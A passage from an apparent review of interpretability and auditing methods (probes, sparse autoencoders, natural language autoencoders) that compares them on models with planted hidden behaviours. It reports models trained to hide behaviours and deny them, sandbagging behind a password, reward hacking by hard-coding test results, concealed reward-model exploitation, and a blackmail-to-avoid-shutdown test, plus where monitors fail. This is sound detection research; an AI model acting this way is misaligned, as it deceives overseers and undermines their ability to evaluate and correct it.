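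Black-box edits there showed more bias when the prompt stated whether the speaker was Black or white. All four models convicted Black speakers less often, by 6 to 15 points, although steering towards the Black end raised convictions in all four. Cyberey and colleagues take this conflict as a sign that prompt edits are unreliable, and suggest that the models don't always associate a dialect with the same group as the dataset does. Both effects may also be real, if the models respond differently to a stated race than to one they infer. An auditor would then have to report both, because a court's documents might state a defendant's race or only hint at it.

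## Reading concepts from internal activations

Steering changes how strongly a model represents a concept, but an evaluator may only want to detect the concept. For example, a company might want to know whether its model represents a user as a child or a request as a test. With white-box access, the evaluator can train a probe to detect one chosen concept, use a sparse autoencoder to list candidate concepts without choosing any first, or have a language model describe an activation in words. These methods all need controls because they can produce convincing results that have little to do with the model under study.

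### Probes and control tasks

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model represents the author of a blog post as a teenager. They run the model on posts by authors of known age, save one activation from each post and fit a classifier to the saved activations. Most probes are linear. They multiply each number in the activation h by a learned weight, add up the results and a constant b, and turn the sum into a probability:

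P(teenager) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1 and the probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts w and b to make the known ages as probable as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The evaluator then computes the probe's AUROC on new posts.

The probe must be tested on new posts because a probe with this many weights can fit even random labels. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can generally separate up to 4,097 training examples perfectly, however they are labeled.

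A high score on new posts is still ambiguous. The model may already represent the author's age, or the probe may have learned to work it out from simpler information in the activation, such as which words the post contains. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. The model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have memorised which word goes with which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

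selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe gets 94% on a real task and 70% on the control task, while a larger neural network probe gets 96% and 91%. The larger probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 24 for the linear probe. Its 96% is weak evidence about the model because the larger probe learned meaningless labels nearly as well.

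To check the age probe, the evaluator could give each author a random label, train a second probe to predict those labels, and test it on different posts by the same authors. If the second probe did well, it would have learned to recognise authors, and the age probe might be predicting ages in the same way.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. An evaluator can check this by intervening on the activations, such as with activation patching. The probe may also have learned something narrower than the concept it is named after. For example, a probe for teenage authors trained only on blog posts might respond to slang and miss a teenager's job application.

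### What a sparse autoencoder keeps and loses

A probe can find only the concepts the evaluator thought to look for. Researchers once hoped to get a fuller list of a network's concepts by studying its neurons one at a time, but some neurons seemed to represent several unrelated concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores unrelated concepts on overlapping sets of neurons.

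A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It converts an activation h into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = max(0, E h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

E and D are tables of learned numbers, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the rebuilt activation, ĥ. A common form of training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ, on the size of the features:

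loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The sparsity penalty in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) pushes most features to zero. Without it, the SAE could rebuild activations accurately from a mixture of thousands of features that nobody could interpret.

One basic score for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), usually called L0, is the average number of active features per token. Another is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the SAE's squared error with that of always guessing the average activation. Activating more features per token usually raises FVE, so FVE comparisons are fair only between SAEs with a similar L0.

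A third score measures how much the errors matter to the language model. The evaluator replaces an activation with the SAE's version, lets the run continue and records the model's loss in predicting text. Loss recovered compares this with the loss when the activation is set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 when a layer's activations are replaced with the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction, and 12 when they are replaced with zeros, the SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98%. This high score is weak evidence of a good reconstruction, because zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

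Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested asking instead how much training compute the damage is worth. Suppose the loss of a model trained with a fraction C of the original compute is

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

The loss is 2.0 when C = 1 and 2.2 when C is about 0.03. By this measure, inserting the SAE that recovered 98% of the loss makes the model perform like one trained with about 3% of the compute. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually hurt performance as much as removing more than 90% of the original training compute, and sometimes more than 99%. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed with the general point but warned that the right scaling curve is hard to find. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the objection to using zeros as a baseline doesn't depend on them.

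### Do the features belong to the model?

SAE features come without labels. To label one, a language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a short description. A second language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the feature. If half of 20 passages activate it and the second model sorts 18 correctly, the label scores 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

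A high score shows that the label predicts when the feature is active, but this prediction can be easy. If a feature responds to the word "bank", the label "the word bank" gets an excellent score, although the evaluator could have found the word with a text search.

*SAEBench* (Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues, 2025) scores SAEs on eight measures, including some of the standard ones above and tests of uses such as separating related concepts or removing knowledge from a model. Across more than 200 SAEs, better scores on the standard measures did not reliably lead to better results in use. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested sets of features from small to large, did slightly worse on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts, so a developer who chose an SAE by FVE and L0 alone could easily have rejected them.

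The most worrying control uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on such models and got label scores similar to those for trained models. This is possible because a random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find features for particular words. In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but randomised part of the SAE, for example by fixing its feature directions at random. These SAEs performed nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, including label scores. A good label score therefore cannot show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses, although these results don't mean that SAE features are useless. Evaluators need to report how much better an SAE does than its random versions.

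The model's original neurons are another baseline, and using them takes little compute. Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that people can study most neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but classifiers that had learned from labelled examples usually did better still. Steering the models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for an evaluator who has labels, but one without labels may be able to use neurons instead of an SAE.

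### Asking questions about an activation

An SAE can express an activation only as a sum of features from its fixed list, and someone still has to work out what the features mean together. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Its prompt contains a question, such as "What language is this text in?", and the activation takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens.

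Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. One way to get them is to start a conversation with an instruction, such as to mention quantum mechanics in the next reply, and take an activation from later in the conversation. The oracle receives the activation and a question about the assistant's reply, and learns to give the answer the instruction implies. Its score is the share of other kinds of questions that it answers correctly.

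Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles at Anthropic to interpret Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewording of a question raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10%. The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked why Claude had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The team's simple training method and single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

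An oracle can also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. If asked whether the model represents the user as Russian, it could say yes because the question makes that seem likely. An evaluator can estimate how often this happens by asking the same question with an activation from an unrelated text.

### Turning an activation into text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have contained most of the information in the activation, in some form.

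Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The team therefore begins with a warm start, cutting texts off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be thinking about at each cut. They then train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

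In the second stage, which uses no summaries, the verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations at each step, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the reconstructor's error is small. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for moving too far from the warm start helps keep the text readable.

The score is the same FVE as for sparse autoencoders:

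FVE = 1 − reconstruction error / variance

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the variance is the average squared distance between the original activations and their mean. If the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.5, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

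This training doesn't require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two models could develop a private code, such as one that uses word order to transmit numbers. To test for this, the team shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

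The team also tested whether the descriptions mentioned facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. Results improved during training on all three models, though sometimes only a little. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86% on one classification test. An ordinary language model with the full text would probably have scored highly on all of these tests, so they are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs are needed.

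### False claims about the input

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the input. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text did not mention. Anyone can catch such errors by checking the original text, but claims about what the model was thinking can't be checked this way. There is no obvious reason to expect those claims to be more accurate.

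Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check the claims about the input. It judged about 64% of claims about general themes true, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places and things and 24% of claims about specific details. False claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

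Deleting a true claim from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods in its summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). This advice is sensible, but it is much less helpful to an evaluator who needs a detail, such as which file a model meant to delete.

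The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during the reinforcement learning, even as FVE rose. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report that false claims grew under this kind of training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. They attribute the growth to the goal of reconstructing a single activation. Suppose one description fits activations that follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and another fits only activations of exactly −1 or 1, each equally likely. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the full distribution of activations that fit a description. It curbed the growth in false claims and kept the gains in useful information.

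Another approach is to reward accuracy directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training stage in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the verbaliser's claims with the text and with likely continuations of it. The share of true claims rose substantially, and the verbaliser's other abilities declined little, except its ability to detect concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A description such as "academic event or presentation announcement" is less likely to be wrong than one that names the university, but it gives the reader less information.

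### A good reconstruction from a bad description

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) essentially argues that an NLA's description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark lets someone find a book without telling them what it is about.

Later experiments on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, support the objection. Researchers trained one NLA normally and another from a warm start in which Claude had deliberately made false statements about each text. Their final FVEs were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge rated 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims as plausible and only 0.7% of the other's. The normal NLA's rate had itself fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than either, despite a lower FVE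 of about 0.61, so FVE is also a poor guide to accuracy when comparing models.

The false descriptions may have worked because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and much of an activation can be predicted from the last few words. Bazzani and Mossing measured this on a version of their NLA that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. A reconstructor given only those 12 tokens of the original text, instead of a description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The full NLA reached about 0.8, and its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Much of a high FVE can therefore come from quoting text that an evaluator could already read.

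Longer training can make an NLA less useful even as its reconstructions improve. In the same experiments, on Qwen3-8B, results on every test improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at mentioning how the model might have solved a maths problem and at indicating when a passage of prose was written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that training gradually replaces such information with details that help more with rebuilding the activation.

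The work that tested the false warm start also included a separate run in which every one of Claude's summaries had an added sentence about destroying Carthage. Reinforcement learning soon removed the sentence. So the training does discard statements that carry no information about the activation, but it seems much less able to correct false statements that carry some information.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) separates reconstruction from faithfulness and judges each claim in a description individually. A claim is faithful only if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. So a description with one faithful claim and four invented ones doesn't pass as a whole, even if the faithful claim is enough to reconstruct the activation. The definition doesn't address whether the model later uses the information.

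### Guessing from the text

A true description of a model's activations may contain nothing that couldn't be learned without internal access. If a text is obviously a child's homework, a tool that describes the author as a child could have inferred this from the text. Researchers call information that only the model's internals can supply "privileged information", and obtaining it is the main reason to seek white-box access.

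*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a verbaliser, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, conveys information that the original text doesn't provide. It does this by giving the verbaliser the text instead of the activation. On some of the tasks used to evaluate these tools, the activation added nothing. A high score on those tasks therefore can't show that a tool reads the model's internal state.

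An NLA's verbaliser never sees the text, which only partly prevents it from adding its own inferences. It could still recover much of the text from the activation and draw conclusions that the model under study may never have drawn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that a linear probe has less capacity to invent things. They also think a single activation gives the verbaliser less material for extra inferences than a full transcript would.

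Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that Qwen3-8B seems to represent but can't report. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of a student writing in English, and removed documents that gave the answer away. Then they asked Qwen about each fact in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with NLA descriptions of activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with only the descriptions for almost every wording.

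This is some of the best evidence that descriptions add information, but there are other possible explanations. Qwen received between 32 and 64 sampled descriptions for each document, and these may have contained inferences that it would otherwise have had to make itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summaries for the warm start, so the verbaliser might also have learned from Claude how to infer an author's background. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, which shows that the documents contained clues Qwen didn't use.

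A stricter test uses a question that the text alone can't answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. Sometimes Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and sometimes it gave the same wrong answer either way. Both groups of prompts contain the same kind of hint, so a judge can't tell them apart without knowing how the hint affected Qwen. The NLA's score on this test rose early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the design changes helped, possibly because an activation contains little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

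Another response is to generate text that causes a given activation, or one close to it, instead of describing the activation. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. Anyone can check a passage by running it through the original model and measuring the cosine similarity between the resulting activation and the given one, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. In tests on Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity after subtracting what all activations have in common was 0.80 on average for a single generated passage and 0.87 for the best of 64. The best match from a search of 10 million tokens of web text scored 0.60.

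Another test checked whether a reader could learn anything useful from the passages. A judge saw eight texts from each method and had to pick the concept behind a steering vector from ten options. There were two sets of vectors, the first representing ordinary text concepts and the second representing persona behaviours.

| Method | Text concepts | Persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Generated passages | 95.8% | 83.7% |
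| NLA descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The passages did about as well as the NLA and were about a quarter as long. The reader doesn't have to trust a verbaliser's claims, but still has to guess what the passages have in common. The passages can also miss information that is hard to put into a natural sentence. De Schamphelaere and colleagues planted secret triggers in a model and gave their method the directions that detect them. Its passages named the trigger 69% of the time when it was an ordinary word such as "violin", but never when it was a three-digit code.

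### Editing a description to change behaviour

Interventions provide the strongest evidence that NLA descriptions are related to a model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA description at the line break mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written any of the second line.

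The team then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. The difference between them, Δ, gives a direction, which the team added to the model's activation h at the line break with a strength of α:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it worked on the smaller Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme planning.

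One weakness of this experiment is that the reconstructor might turn any text about a mouse into a direction that makes the model write "mouse", even if the original description was wrong about the rabbit.

A second experiment partly avoids the problem. The team told Claude in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, and the team edited them so that even numbers brought a penalty instead. Adding the resulting direction at a single token made Claude give odd numbers much more often than adding a random direction did. This is better evidence that the NLA had found a cause of the behaviour, because the edit changed a belief about the situation rather than the wording of the answer.

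The example is small and fragile. Claude's choice between odd and even depended on minor details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the behaviour through the public API. A random direction is also an easy baseline to beat. A harder test would be to make the same change from reward to penalty in a description of unrelated text, and see whether the resulting direction works just as well.

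### From research tool to monitor

An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so it is too slow to run on everything a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only a little arithmetic per activation, so they are much easier to use at scale.

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the number of descriptions needed by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped detect invented records, which Qwen sometimes produced when a tool was broken, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the passage. But averaging hid the secret word that other Qwen models had learned to keep, since the word showed up mainly at the first token of the reply. The choice of layer also matters. For six of those secret words,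 an NLA trained on a late layer found the word more reliably when given activations from an earlier one. A description that doesn't mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

Demand for such tools has nevertheless grown as models' written reasoning has become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Lindsey adds that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs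 in production, but that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

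## Inside and outside methods compared on the same task

Reading a model's activations takes more access and effort than prompting it, so an evaluator needs to know whether activations reveal anything that prompting doesn't. Several research groups have tested this by applying inside and outside methods to the same target. Most of them used models with a deliberately planted behaviour, so they could score an auditor's answer as right or wrong.

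### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, where earlier studies had only a handful. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in particular circumstances.

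The team trained four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations in which an assistant behaves that way, and two from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had done so. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to. A lighter version of this training used conversations with the admissions edited out. A stricter version also penalised the original admissions, and its models admitted less.

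The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set its system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that any guess described the planted behaviour. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 runs per tool.

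| Tool added to plain chat | Type | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper model | black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | black-box | 30.9% |
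| Steering towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target raw text, without the usual chat format, and lets it continue. The second tool makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool, runs them all and returns the results to the agent.

The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Their benefit depended on how the target model was trained. On models trained on documents and given the lighter training against admissions, the tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same lighter training, it stayed at about 34%. With the stricter training,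 the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the white-box tools than with plain chat.

The best black-box tool, text completion with a helper, also did much better on models that had learned from documents than on those that had learned from conversations. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two document-trained groups. All four groups are the same size, so its overall average of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the two conversation-trained groups. Continuing raw text closely resembles training on documents, which probably explains much of the difference. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than plain chat.

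These results show that an auditor can often do well without activations, but they don't show that public access is enough. All three of the best tools need control over the format of the conversation, which many public chat services don't offer. An outsider who can send only ordinary messages has roughly the same access as the agent with plain chat, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all three tools.

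### Why good tools failed to help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence and still didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe several causes.

One explanation is that the agent made poor use of its tools. When it had text completion without a helper, it didn't call the tool at all in two thirds of runs. With prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway. Adding the helper raised success by roughly 17 to 23 points, although it gave the agent no more access to the target. That gain was much larger than the one from white-box tools on their best group.

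Another cause is distraction. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with plain chat. They were better at noticing that a model deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at noticing a strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty made targets claim faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort investigating them.

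The agent also struggled to turn evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It did better with a model sceptical of AI regulation, where features about AI governance raised its success from 1 run in 16 to 8. An activation oracle raised it to 14, and two of the black-box tools with helpers raised it to 15.

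A tool's score in this benchmark depends on both the tool and the agent using it, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger agent might get more from the same output. The set-up may also have put some white-box tools at a disadvantage. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, and those activations may show no trace of a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. The team also refined its tools on 12 models that all had the lighter training, which may partly explain why the tools did worse on the other models.

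### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) gave the auditor a much narrower task. They trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender.

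The auditor was a small language model. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange and the output of the method under test. They gave it one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, prefilling the target's answer or having it write the user's turn led to success rates above 90% for the instruction and the gender, where random guessing gets the gender right 50% of the time. Methods that read activations also helped in those two settings, but less. No method worked well for the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, and prefilling did noticeably better when the prompt asked for it in another language.

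Cywiński and colleagues explain the weaker white-box results by noting that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations during a refusal. On ordinary prompts, where the model needed the secret to write its reply, information from its activations improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same kind of information from the original model, before the secret training, didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original could already partly decode. This control shows that the auditor wasn't simply benefiting from extra words related to the prompt.

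How researchers build a target can also change which methods look best. In an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations. The models' activations became biased towards the secret, which made white-box methods unrealistically effective at finding the word. The team then added at least ten times as many unrelated examples, and the advantage disappeared.

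### Deliberate underperformance

Outside methods did much worse when the target was hiding an ability. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, which didn't know the password, had to identify the sandbagging models.

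The second team misjudged most of the models. The underperforming ones imitated a weaker model so closely that the team could not reliably detect them by reading their answers or questioning them. Some of the honest models looked suspicious because they had odd but harmless habits. Probes for deception gave better evidence, but harmless habits such as double negatives could also trigger them.

Further training was the most effective method. Training on one correct worked answer from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, but the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, argues that detection still matters because underperformance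 could be a sign of other deception. It adds that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model, and that correct examples are hard to write for open-ended tasks.

The results probably differ from AuditBench's because a model with a planted habit displays it once the auditor finds the right prompt, whereas a model that imitates a weaker one well is hard to distinguish from it. The contest involved only one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, so Taylor and colleagues give no general detection rates. They also caution that underperformance a model chose for its own reasons might be harder to train away than the kind they planted. But a model that reasons in writing about when to underperform might be easier to catch.

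### Finding a root cause without the training data

The strongest result for an inside method comes from an audit with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, favour these habits. Further training taught it to exploit these supposed biases and to hide this. To succeed, an auditor had to find this common cause of the habits.

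Anthropic had used the same planted objective in a 2025 blind contest between four teams of researchers. Three teams found it, but success depended on access to the training data, where an auditor could look for the invented documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the human teams with an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied its tools. According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical winning run, the agent got the target to display a habit, then found the habit described in the NLA's output as a known bias of reward models.

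An auditor with the right data may not need an NLA. Agents that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately and gained nothing more from an NLA. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages, and an NLA did help them.

Several details of the experiment favoured the NLA. The researchers built it from copies of the target, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented documents, as they would in an audit of a real model. They also trained it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not their common cause, and the auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules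 to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the older rules undervalued it. That change is reasonable, but it favours tools that produce such evidence. Even with these advantages, the agent failed at least 85% of the time without the training data, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of strange habits the agent found.

### Why there is no single ranking

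The four studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| Study | Target | Auditor | What the auditor had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | Llama 3.3 70B | agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 | name an unknown behaviour, with ten guesses |
| Secret knowledge | Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 4B or Llama 3.1 8B | find a secret of a known kind, with one or five guesses |
| Underperformance contest | Llama 3.3 70B | three or four people | judge which models underperformed, and on which tests |
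| NLA audit | Claude Haiku 3.5 | agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | explain many habits by one cause |

Any of these differences could change which method does best. An auditor who knows that the secret is the user's gender can use a list of vaguely feminine words from the activations, while one who doesn't know what to look for may ignore the same list. Allowing ten guesses favors a tool that suggests many possibilities, even if most are wrong. The tools also differed, since AuditBench didn't include NLAs and the NLA audit didn't include the helper models that did well in AuditBench. Sparse autoencoders helped with the secrets but made no reliable difference in the NLA audit, where the researchers had trained them only on generic text.

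In all four studies, the researchers also trained the trait into the model deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, so a trait that arises by accident may be harder to find with internal methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one accidental case, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. NLA descriptions referred to the language long before the model used it, as though the user were a Russian speaker. The team suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. The training data independently supported this explanation, but nobody tested whether an auditor with only the transcripts would have reached it too.

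### Stated and internally measured evaluation awareness

The simplest outside measure of evaluation awareness is the share of transcripts in which the model writes that it may be in a test. Auditors use internal measures to look for awareness that the model doesn't state.

For the inside measure, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript and used an NLA to describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the descriptions. The grading model's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

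The internal measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never stated any awareness. The internal measure was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software problems. It was below 1% on a sample of real conversations from Claude.ai.

A threshold of 5% is less demanding than it sounds. If each description has a small chance q of wrongly mentioning a test, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts with at least one such error is

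false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

An error rate of just 1 in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 4.9% of transcripts. The researchers chose the threshold after finding references to testing in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Two cases in 50 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. The 16% and 26% figures are therefore more convincing than a figure just above 5% would be. The low rate in real conversations is also evidence against a high general error rate.

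The internal measure can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. Stated awareness exceeded 5% in only one evaluation, which tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and the internal figure there was lower. Each sample covered only fifty tokens of a response that runs to thousands, so most samples missed the short passage where the model mentioned a test. But the descriptions of tokens right next to such a passage didn't mention a test either, and the researchers don't yet know why.

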